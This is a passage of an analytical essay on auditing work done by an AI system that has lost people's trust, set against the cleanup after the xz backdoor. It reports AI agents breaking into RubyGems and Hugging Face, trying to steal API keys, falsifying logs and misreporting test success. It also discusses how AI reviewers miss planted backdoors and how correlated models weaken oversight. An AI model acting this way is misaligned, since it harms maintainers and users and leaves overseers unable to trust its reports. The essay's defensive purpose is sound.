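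OpenAI then also confirmed the link to RubyGems. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that a broader review of agents' activity was continuing.

The task may have been benign, but the researchers found that the agents had also tried to steal API keys, the secret codes that let a program act for a user. Anyone with a stolen key could have uploaded packages in that user's name. RubyGems searched for signs that the theft had worked and found none, though the researchers said they could not rule it out entirely.

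As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI had never told RubyGems about its role. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, thought that either OpenAI's searches of its logs had missed the attack or OpenAI knew and chose to stay silent, and he considered both bad. A less damning version of the first explanation is that OpenAI's review had not reached those records yet.

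The RubyGems attack shows the risk of starting a search from the last known incident. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity evaluations because that was where OpenAI's agents had misbehaved. The RubyGems agents seem to have been gathering council documents and other public information, a task few people would have ranked as high-risk.

### Harmful actions and harmful work

These searches were mainly for actions that were harmful in themselves, such as entering someone else's system, uploading malware or deceiving a maintainer. An investigator can describe such actions in advance and look for them in a transcript. But planting a flaw may involve no suspicious action. To sabotage the Landlock check, Tan edited a file and committed the change, as he had done hundreds of times for honest reasons. Someone searching a record of his commands for break-ins would have missed that change.

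A full transcript of Tan's work would still have been useful in the xz case, because it would have shown him altering build-to-host.m4 before he packed the tarball. The repository did not show that change. An AI system's transcript may also include its stated reasons. Willison noticed that one of the RubyGems agents had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler" in a comment. But if a flaw appears in neither the stated reasons nor the comments, a reviewer still has to find it in the code.

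Some of the checks in 2026 concerned stored work. Hugging Face found that the intruder had been able to change its private source code, so it had to consider whether anything it distributed had changed too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, reports that the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that agents modified one private repository at Hugging Face, but nobody merged or released the change.

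Inside OpenAI, an agent had substituted its own version of a trusted container image. Investigators found no evidence that any other job had used that version. Both companies were checking whether an intruder's change had got in and spread, as the distributions did when they looked for copies of xz 5.6.1. The companies could compare files with trusted originals, but Collin had none for most of Tan's code, because Tan had written it as part of his normal role.

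OpenAI's treatment of the research model was closer to a revert. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and had locked away the files that contain them. Two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the one involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which its staff had just identified. OpenAI could do this without deciding which parts of the models were at fault, much as Debian went back to an older xz before anyone had read the commits. But withdrawing a model does not affect code or research that people have already taken from it.

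The accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI do not describe anyone rereading code or research they had already accepted from these models. Such code or research very probably existed, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public and OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used its most advanced models for coding.

A re-review may have seemed unnecessary. Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar conduct outside tests. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass an evaluation whose designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break in the permitted way. Cheating under those conditions does not show that an agent wants to hide a backdoor in ordinary software.

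The model has shown that it may try to make a failed task look successful, which could affect ordinary work too. Code might pass its tests without doing what its users need, or a research report might include results from an experiment that never ran. Neither requires a break-in, so the searches of July and August would have missed both. Someone would have to read the code and run the experiments to find these problems.

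## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

AI systems can do much of the first reading, often cheaply. In XZ Utils, Cantina's AI agent found the empty-index fault that human readers had missed for years. An organisation that distrusted an AI contributor might have a hundred times as many changes to check as Collin had, and would need this kind of help. But AI reviewers miss many of the backdoors that testers plant, and they also flag sound code. People have to investigate each alarm, which can cost far more than the scan.

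Most of the published evidence on AI review concerns honest mistakes. Less of it covers how well AI systems find a deliberately hidden backdoor, and almost none covers whether they notice that a change does something other than what its commit message describes.

### Honest mistakes in source code

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the largest search so far, in which Mythos Preview, an advanced version of Claude, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings before anyone reports them, although some maintainers ask for them unchecked. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

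This is a high rate, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities Claude missed, because nobody knows how many the projects contain. The firms had also reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing those that looked most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found that among the entries in Anthropic's public ledger rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Claude's ratings would therefore give an auditor limited help in deciding what to check first.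 Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and refiles them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have published a fuller account in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

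So 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standard, which the project had recently raised. Stenberg notes that 11% is below the 2026 average for vulnerability reports to curl. But AI-generated reports had done worse earlier in the year, when he stopped paying rewards for bug reports because fewer than 5% of the AI-generated ones were valid, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026). The rewards had encouraged people to submit whatever a model produced.

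Curl also provides some evidence that a scan can miss vulnerabilities. In the spring, Mythos reported five findings, and the maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability. A community effort then found many more, and a single release fixed 18, as SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports. Some of the 18 may have been introduced after the scan, but one had been in the code for 25 years.

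Smaller models do much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5 on 224 source files. All three often flagged harmless code, and a large share of their detections were wrong. These results matter to organisations that would run such models on their own computers to avoid sending private code to an outside company.

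### Kroah-Hartman's changing estimates

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who led the response to the University of Minnesota patches, has given several estimates of how often models are wrong about the Linux kernel. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Slashdot, he said he had used "a really stupid prompt" to ask a model for problems and fixes, and it returned 60. About a third of the fixes were wrong, though even those pointed to a fairly real problem. The rest were right but needed cleaning up.

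In his slides for a later talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) writes that the best models are "still wrong ¼ the time". In August, posting as gregkh (2026), he announced that he would refuse AI-generated patches for the kernel's staging drivers, except security fixes that the sender had tested on the relevant hardware. He linked to a message, quoted in a reply, in which he calls models very good at finding suspected security problems but says at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful".

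Techzine (2026) attributes a much worse count to him, in which only four of 30 flagged vulnerabilities were legitimate. The article doesn't give the date of the count or the model he used. His own estimates of the share that is wrong have ranged from a quarter to a third. That difference is too small to show a trend, especially as some estimates refer to fixes and others to findings. He has become stricter about accepting generated patches, but he still advises people to run models on their own code and fix what they find.

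### Backdoors hidden in compiled programs

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the xz problem in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and the SSH server Dropbear, and then compiled the programs. They gave AI agents the compiled files and tools for analysing machine code, but not the source. In most tasks, an agent had to locate the function containing the backdoor.

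Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 49% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro in 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 37%. When a program was clean, the models still reported a problem 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and they think a skilled analyst could have found them fairly easily.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to recognize a backdoor that the testers had added to dnsmasq, which gives computers their network addresses. The backdoor's seven lines ran any command contained in a certain kind of network message. The model found the function and the call that ran the command, but concluded that they were probably part of dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from. Tan's backdoor commits also came with plausible explanations, so a reviewer that accepts the first innocent explanation would be of little use against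 someone like him.

The models differ in how they trade detection against false alarms. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same test, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false alarm rate of 17%. The test is too small to establish that GPT-5.2 Codex's false alarm rate is near zero. Even a test of 100 clean programs with no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

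The best detection rate rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, so more recent models may well do better. The scans are also cheap. Quesma lists average costs of $0.01 to $7.07 for checking one clean copy of Dropbear, and times of 3 to 80 minutes.

### Does a change do what its message says?

No published test seems to measure how often AI systems notice that a commit's message doesn't match its change. Such a test would be useful because several of Tan's harmful commits had misleading messages. He described part of the backdoor as a correction of typos, and the commit that disabled the Landlock sandbox as a stricter test for it.

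An AI agent could check some claims by experiment. For the Landlock commit, it could have built xz with CMake before and after the change, on a system that supports Landlock, to see whether the sandbox was still there. But the xz case also shows the method's limits. Tan's message to OSS-Fuzz about ifunc was true, and the backdoor's trigger had no message to check because he never committed it.

*Not In My Git Yard* presents LILY, the tool that comes closest to this kind of check, though it isn't a language model. LILY ignores the message and compares how two versions of a program behave. It feeds the new version automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which types of request, such as opening a file, each input causes the program to make to the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that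 the same input did not cause in the old one.

In tests on 13 backdoored and 432 safe commits, LILY detected the backdoors 90% of the time, with false alarms on 0.2% of the safe commits. For complete releases, the detection rate was 83% and the false alarm rate was 4.3%. The paper lists three past attacks that LILY would probably have stopped, but xz is not among them. LILY would probably miss something like the Landlock sabotage, because losing the sandbox affects every run in the same way, and the tool would treat the unprotected behaviour as normal for the new version.

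### Ten planted flaws in 100,000 changes

An illustrative calculation shows why false alarms matter so much. An AI contributor has made 100,000 changes, and 10 contain a planted flaw. A reviewer detects 80% of planted flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the other changes:

10 × 80% = 8 planted flaws flagged

99,990 × 2% ≈ 2,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 250 is a planted flaw, even though the reviewer raises no alarm on 98% of the sound changes. Anthropic's 94.2% doesn't contradict this, because it is the share of reviewed alarms that were real problems. Most of those problems were presumably honest mistakes, but someone looking for planted flaws would still have to examine them.

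Someone has to investigate all 2,008 alarms in a second stage. Techzine reports that an unstructured AI-generated report takes two to eight hours to process. At that rate, the second stage would take about 4,000 to 16,000 hours, or roughly two to nine years of one person's work. At $100 an hour, it would cost $400,000 to $1.6 million. The first stage would cost $100,000 if scanning each change cost a dollar.

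| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Planted flaws among all alarms | Hours for the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 28,000 | 0.03% | 56,000 to 224,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.4% | 4,000 to 16,000 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 4% | 420 to 1,700 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 89% | 18 to 72 |

Every row assumes 80% detection. The 28% rate comes from the test by Grabowski and colleagues, where it applied to whole programs, so it might be very different for single changes. The 0.2% is LILY's rate for commits, and 0.001% is the highest rate that Grabowski and colleagues would accept in a practical tool.

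The second stage would miss some flaws too. If its reviewers recognised 70% of the planted flaws they were shown, they would find five or six of the original ten. Long runs of false alarms could make them worse at recognising flaws. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people analysing compiled programs with an AI assistant, found that false positives harmed their trust and performance.

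Full human review might still take longer. If a person needed 15 minutes for each change, reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, so even the slowest second stage at a 2% false-alarm rate would save about a third of the work. False alarms would add little work for a project the size of XZ Utils. Among Tan's 690 commits, the same reviewer would flag about seven of the nine harmful ones and 14 others. One person could check those 21 in one to four weeks.

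Developers can reduce the number of alarms by requiring proof, such as an input that makes the program crash. The curl maintainers received such demonstrations with their reports, and Kroah-Hartman's condition about testing on real hardware is similar. A crash test suits memory errors but not a change that quietly disables a protection, because such a change doesn't make the program crash.

### When the reviewer is related to the author

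When one copy of a model reviews another's code, it will often miss the mistakes the author missed, because both have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This can happen without any bad intent. If the author did intend to hide a flaw, it could also test versions of the flaw on a copy of the reviewer and keep one that passed.

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of planted flaws will both miss only 9% if their errors are independent (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same flaws, they will both miss 30%, and the second review adds nothing. For cases in between, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation r between their errors:

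0.09 + 0.21r

Here r is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of about 13%.

Using a different company's model helps, but probably not enough to make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same for more capable models and warns that changing the architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. An organisation that picked the two best models available might therefore get less independence than it expected.

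*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In the formula above, 0.77 would give a joint miss rate of about 25%, close to the 30% for a single reviewer. But forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because any two sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Programming provides some direct evidence. Techzine reports that different companies' models invent the same names for software packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. A second model might accept such a package for the same reason the first one suggested it.

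Tools that work differently provide more independence. LILY, for example, observes what a program does and shares no weights with the suspected author. Its developers still identify five ways an attacker might try to evade it, such as splitting the backdoor into parts. Human reviewers would also add a different perspective, provided they don't rely too much on an AI's account of the code. In EURECOM's study, the best analysts asked for a summary when they first opened a function and then continued by hand. But if the summary came from a model related to the suspected author, the analyst could start with that model's misunderstanding of the code.

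Another precaution would be to hide the author's message from the reviewer until the reviewer has described the change in its own words. This seems worthwhile given the dnsmasq failure, but that failure doesn't prove it would work, because the model came up with the innocent explanation itself in that case.

Quesma has published which of its tasks each model solved and which it failed. Anyone choosing a pair of models can use these results to check, before testing the pair with planted faults, whether both missed the same backdoors.

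## Which steps carry over to an AI contributor, and which do not?

Besides reviewing Jia Tan's work, people first cut off his access and went back to older versions, and later checked release files, other projects and users' computers. An organisation that came to distrust an AI system could copy most of these steps. It would often have better records than Collin had, but it would have far more work to check and probably no recent version without the system's code.

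Some writers have compared xz with AI contributors, mostly to warn of future attacks. In May 2026, developers of the Fedora distribution discovered an AI agent working through a contributor's account. A developer of the Anaconda installer wrote on Fedora's mailing list that the agent had at first looked like an eager newcomer, and that an automated attempt at an xz-like attack might look very similar. The website FastCode, quoted by LWN, argues that maintainers have no realistic way to verify that a helpful contributor with months of solid commits is a real person. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* repeats FastCode's point that Tan needed years to build his record of patches, whereas a language model can generate such patches automatically. If so, a long history of useful work is weaker evidence of good faith than it used to be, because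 it takes much less effort to produce.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes that AI systems assemble software from modules that people have reviewed and certified, with records of how each was built. It cites xz as a warning, but xz would probably have qualified as a trusted module until February 2024, since a known maintainer signed its releases. The build records might have helped more than the certificate, because they could have shown that the tarballs were not generated automatically from the repository.

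None of these writers discusses cleaning up after an AI system that people had trusted. Except where a source is cited, the comparisons below are untested inferences from the events of 2024.

### How much would there be to check?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A post on Redwood Research's blog likewise argued that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. This might help an auditor, because deleting low-value code is easier than reviewing it.

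In August 2026, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at once, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two in 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic would need at least 20,000 full-time reviewers to spend one minute on each.

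Anthropic reported all these figures itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers. Most organisations have far less AI-written work, but the same steps would apply to them.

| Step in 2024 | What it needed | Would an AI developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Control of accounts, servers and keys | Yes, unless others hold copies of the model |
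| Choose a trusted version | A usable release from before Tan | Often not |
| List the work | A name on each change | Partly, because the labels have gaps |
| Review it | People who knew the code and had time | Too few of them |
| Verify derived files | The source and a repeatable process | Yes for most software, seldom for trained models |
| Check other projects | The same name used in public | Yes inside the company, but not for customers' work |
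| Trace users | Lists of installed versions | Only if it had recorded what each dataset, model and test fed into |

### Cutting access without losing the reviewer

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can stop every copy from one place, whereas in 2024 Collin, GitHub and the distributions each had to act separately. But stopping 30,000 agents at once would leave many jobs half done, and someone would have to find out which agents had been moving data or changing a live system.

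The developer might also lose some of its defences. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. If Anthropic stopped trusting Claude, it would have to replace the author and one of the reviewers at the same time.

GitHub's suspension of the xz repository showed why investigators need continued access to the evidence. An AI developer should therefore leave its repositories readable and store the model's weights securely instead of deleting them. Without the weights, nobody could run the model again to study its behavior.

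### No clean version to go back to

Python still bundled xz 5.2.5, which contained none of Tan's work. Anthropic would have to go back to before February 2025 to find a codebase in which Claude had written only a few percent of the code. Even that codebase would contain some chatbot-written code, because Anthropic's staff copied short pieces into their editors by hand between 2023 and 2025, and such code is hard to recognise later.

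Going back that far would also discard much more code than it did for xz. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024, one quarter's work equals two years' at the old rate. Most of the newer code probably depends on other new code, so the remaining programs would often not run.

The problem is smaller if only one version of the model is suspected. The developer could then return to the code as it was the day before that version came into use, which might be only a few months ago. But this helps only if the fault is new in that version. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so an earlier one might have the same fault.

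An organisation could also revert one component at a time, for example by restoring an old version of the login system while keeping everything around it current. Debian could do this for xz because xz was a separate package with a version number. Inside one large codebase, people would have to work out which parts they can revert separately.

### Whose work is it?

Colomar could list Tan's commits with a single search because Git stores an author's name with each one. Anthropic measures Claude's share with software that attributes lines of code, and concedes that the software has gaps. The lines not attributed to Claude also include code that other programs generated.

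Many files have more than one author. According to the review notes on Tukaani, Collin wrote almost all of the RISC-V filter, but Tan added macros (named shortcuts for repeated code) and improved some comments, and Collin then edited those additions. Labeling such a file with one name would be wrong. When an engineer has corrected a few lines of an AI system's code, the safest rule is to treat the whole file as the system's work. This adds to the list of files to review but avoids deciding who was responsible for each line.

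Many copies of one model may be contributing, which creates a problem that the xz investigators did not face in 2024. If a flaw comes from the model's weights, every copy is suspect, whichever team it worked for. If it comes from a malicious instruction that one agent read on a website, only the agents that read the instruction or used that agent's output are suspect. Until investigators knew the cause, they would have to treat every copy as suspect.

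### What would the review cost?

Collin was auditing by 30 March 2024. His statement on the backdoor, published under the name Larhzu, dates version 1.0 of the review notes to 29 May, 60 days later. Dividing Tan's commits by those days gives a rough pace:

690 / 60 = 11.5 commits a day

100,000 / 11.5 ≈ 8,700 reviewer-days

One person would need almost 24 years, or 24 people would need a year.

Calendar time is a poor measure of effort, however. Nobody has published how many hours Collin worked each day, and he also used those 60 days to check tarballs, restore the project's website and prepare new releases. He did not read each of the 690 commits, since many are copies and his notes leave out the earliest and the trivial ones. He published a first draft on 15 April, after 16 days. If he had done most of the reading by then, his pace was closer to 43 commits a day, and 100,000 commits would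 take about 2,300 days at that rate.

The same 60 days are compatible with very different amounts of work:

| Assumption about Collin's work | Time per commit | Time for 100,000 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day, all 690 commits | 10 minutes | 17,000 hours |
| Eight hours a day, all 690 commits | 42 minutes | 70,000 hours |
| Eight hours a day, only half the commits | 83 minutes | 139,000 hours |

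The amount of work in a commit also varies. One of Tan's commits added over 500 lines, while another disabled the sandbox with a single dot. An AI system may split its work into smaller or larger commits than Tan did, and no published figures allow a comparison.

Reviewers of an AI system's work would probably be slower than Collin, who had written much of the surrounding code himself. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had last written code about five months earlier. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two selected quotations, but both employees would have to relearn a system before they could audit it.

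Anthropic studied its own staff and estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce, according to Inc. Russia. In the same report, a Drexel University professor warns that after months of reliable work from an AI system, people get used to checks that rarely change anything. Anthropic says human code review is already a bottleneck, so an audit would have to take reviewers away from a queue that is too long.

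### What should people read first?

Three properties can help an auditor decide which of 100,000 commits to read first. Reach is how many people and systems depend on a piece of work, and what it can change. Opacity is how hard it is to tell by reading whether the work does what it should. Ease of replacement is how little effort it would take to discard the work and redo it.

Collin never described such a system, but several of his decisions fit one:

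| Work | Reach | Opacity | Ease of replacement | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompression code in xz | Every program that opens .xz files | Medium | Hard | Read early and carefully |
| Binary test files in xz | Everyone who builds the software | High | Easy | Delete, and generate new ones |
| Translations in xz | Text on the screen | Low, with originals to compare | Easy | Compare mechanically |
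| An AI system's script for one finished analysis | One report | Low | Easy | Archive, unless the report still matters |
| An AI system's filter for training data | Every model trained on the result | High | Medium | Check early, by its results as well as its code |

Code can affect much more than its author realises. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on the xz libraries, directly or through other packages. Even a small script can have a large effect if it contains a password or controls which changes get tested.

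This sorting is most useful for reducing the number of commits that reviewers have to read. Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 commits belong to code that nobody uses any more, and another 25,000 to code that people could easily replace. At Collin's pace, reading the other 15,000 would take about 1,300 reviewer-days instead of 8,700. Writing the replacements would also take work, and they would add little assurance if another copy of the suspected model wrote them.

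An attacker who knew the review order could hide a flaw in the work that reviewers look at last. Tan put the payload in a directory of test data, which a hasty reviewer would have ranked low. Reviewers should therefore also read a small random sample of the work they ranked lowest.

### Data, trained models and other people's projects

Collin compared each tarball with the repository because the tarball was supposed to be derived from it. An AI developer can check many similar pairs. It can rebuild programs from source and rerun a data filter on the original documents, then compare the results with the stored versions. A match shows that the stored result came from that code and input, but a bad filter would produce the same bad result again.

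Trained models are harder to verify by rebuilding than ordinary software. Repeating a large training run is very expensive, and small differences in the calculations usually produce different weights even when nothing is wrong. A developer can test how the model behaves, but can't show that it is clean by comparing its weights with those from a second run.

Searching other projects worked for xz because Tan had used one name. It was slightly harder in the Fedora case, which involved several accounts. Adam Williamson of Fedora reviewed everything the suspicious account had done in the bug tracker that year. Links in the bug reports led him to two GitHub accounts and another on the site of KDE, a desktop software project, and he asked other people to check what else those accounts had touched. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that several upstream projects received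 changes from the agent and that some were accepted. The Anaconda team reverted one change, but two related ones had already been released in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS.

An AI developer could run such a search inside its own company without relying on account names, because its records show which model did what. The developer can also tell customers which model version to distrust and when they used it, but only the customers know which of its code they kept.

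### Experiments that nobody ran

Code review can find flaws only in work that exists. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which Claude agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week.

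Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If nobody had tried it there, a reviewer would have found correct code, genuine numbers and a conclusion that was too broad, but no bad commit. An AI system that wanted to mislead people, or an honest but careless one, could get the same effect by leaving out an experiment that would have contradicted its conclusion or by stopping when the numbers looked right.

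The closest parallel in xz is the missing test program for the threaded decoder, an omission that did not appear in any commit either. But the decoder's users could eventually notice that it failed, while a missing experiment may have no users to notice the gap.

A reviewer could ask an independent researcher to read only the question and list the experiments it calls for, then compare that list with what the AI system ran. The transcripts may also show experiments that the system considered and dropped. Dropped experiments are weak evidence of bad faith, because researchers drop most of their ideas. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

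These choices are a growing part of what AI systems do. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, where "led" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic based this figure on Slack messages and other internal records.

### What can transcripts prove?

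Collin had to rely on memory for some of his verdicts because he and Tan had talked in chats. In the 2022 mailing-list argument, he had written that Tan was helping "a lot off-list". In a reader's comment on LWN, *A backdoor in xz*, helsleym (2024) pointed out that this made Tan's activities harder to audit. An AI system's conversations with staff, by contrast, are usually on record.

A transcript can prove that a report is false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. The finished code would have shown only that a test was missing, which could have had an innocent explanation.

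A transcript without such a contradiction proves much less. The agent may have left out its reasons, or it may have introduced a flaw without noticing. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack found that some agents had falsified records of their actions. Developers also do not examine every record. Anthropic reviews some internal traffic only by sampling, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

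An internal search is faster when all the records have one owner, because nobody has to look for an old copy of the repository or persuade GitHub to restore a deleted discussion. The owner can also compare transcripts with network logs and stored files to see whether any transcripts are missing.

But outsiders then depend on that owner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers, who had unusually good access, had found most informative. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. This may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's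 summary, whereas anyone with a copy of the xz repository can repeat Collin's commands.

Embedding evaluators in the company may help only partly. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The two companies already run a joint business group. Collin was also judging work he had approved himself, but he could not stop strangers from checking his answer.

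### What can running the model again prove?

A developer that has kept an AI model's weights can give the model the same task with the same files many times to see whether it repeats a behaviour. The developer can also change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, to find out what causes the behaviour. Nobody could return Tan to January 2024 to see whether he would plant the backdoor again.

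Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the model plants a flaw in one run out of 1,000, then 100 repetitions have a 90% chance of showing nothing:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The developer would need about 3,000 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Repetition can therefore prove that a model is capable of a behaviour and show roughly how often it occurs, but it can't show that a particular commit is safe.

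Repeating an experiment is better evidence about the research result, because the outcome doesn't depend on why the model chose the experiment. It can also be cheap, since the agents in Anthropic's April demonstration used about $18,000 of computing. But rerunning the original code will reproduce any error in it, so a person or an unrelated system should write new code to check an important result.

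### Nine months of work by one model

A made-up example shows how the steps fit together. Over nine months, a model at an AI company has written 3,000 commits, a filter that removes unsuitable documents from training data, and a safety test that three teams now run before each release. Then someone finds a transcript in which the model hid a failed check and reported success.

The company stops the model, stores its weights and leaves all records readable. The three teams have built too much in the past nine months for the company to revert everything, so it reverts only the data filter and uses the old version for new training runs. The teams also postpone any release that depends on the safety test.

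Staff then list the commits that contain the model's code. The company's labels attribute 3,000 commits to the model and 2,000 to people. To check the labels, staff take 100 of the commits labeled as human at random and search the transcripts for the same text. Five contain the model's code, so about 100 of the 2,000 probably do. The list should therefore have about 3,100 commits, and staff have to run the same search on all 2,000 to identify the extra ones.

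At Collin's pace, 3,100 commits would take one reviewer 270 days. But 1,300 of them belong to finished experiments, which the company archives, and 800 to tools that it can replace. That leaves 1,000, which four people could read in about three weeks.

Staff audit the safety test before any of these commits, because three teams have based decisions on it. The test's code might be correct and the test might still miss an important kind of failure. Staff who have not seen the code therefore write down what such a test should cover. They also run the existing test on 20 models deliberately trained to misbehave. If it flags 19 but passes one that misbehaves only in long conversations, they have found a gap that reading the code might not have shown. They then have to retest the released models for that failure.

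The filter comes next. It went through 10 million documents and removed 400,000. Suppose that 200 of these should have stayed, because they describe a fault that the model would rather people did not study. If staff read 1,000 of the removed documents at random, the chance that even one of the 200 is among them is only 39%:

1 − (1 − 200/400,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.39

A much better method is to have someone write a second filter from the same requirements and run it on the same 10 million documents. If the two filters disagree about 3,000 documents, including all 200, a random sample of 100 disagreements will contain about seven of the 200. This only works if the company kept the original documents and wrote down what the filter was for.

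The company can replace the filter in a day, but it also has to find every model already trained without the missing documents. It can retrain the smaller models. It may only be able to test the larger ones for ignorance of the missing subject, which it knows from comparing the filters.

### Is one near miss enough to learn from?

A critic could object that xz was a single, unusual case. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says the world "got really lucky" and that an engineer found the backdoor more or less by accident. One failed attack can't show how often such attacks succeed, or even how good the audit was, since nobody knows whether it missed anything.

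This is a strong objection to using numbers from xz. The pace of 11.5 commits a day comes from one man reading code he knew well, and it might be wrong by a factor of ten for reviewing an AI system's work. The objection is weaker against the comparison of steps. Regardless of what happened with xz, a company can't go back to a clean version that doesn't exist or trace a dataset whose uses it never recorded.

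LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome outside help. It therefore disagrees with the many people who attributed the attack to Collin being overworked and unpaid, an explanation that would make the attack less relevant to a large company. Anthropic's staff are well paid, but they are still short of time for reviews.

Luck made the response easier. Freund found the backdoor five weeks after its release, before it reached the stable version of Debian and before much other software needed the new xz release. An organisation that discovered a problem with its AI system after two years would find every step harder.

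### What if the AI is unreliable but not an enemy?

Tan meant to do harm, whereas an AI system may make mistakes or exaggerate its success. Williamson said nothing he had found in the Fedora agent's work looked "outright malicious". But the agent had submitted an incorrect fix and kept answering objections until a maintainer merged it. Nobody on the list established who was running it. The account's owner said his credentials had been stolen, and Williamson was not sure whether to believe him. Fedora's developers reviewed the agent's work without waiting to find out.

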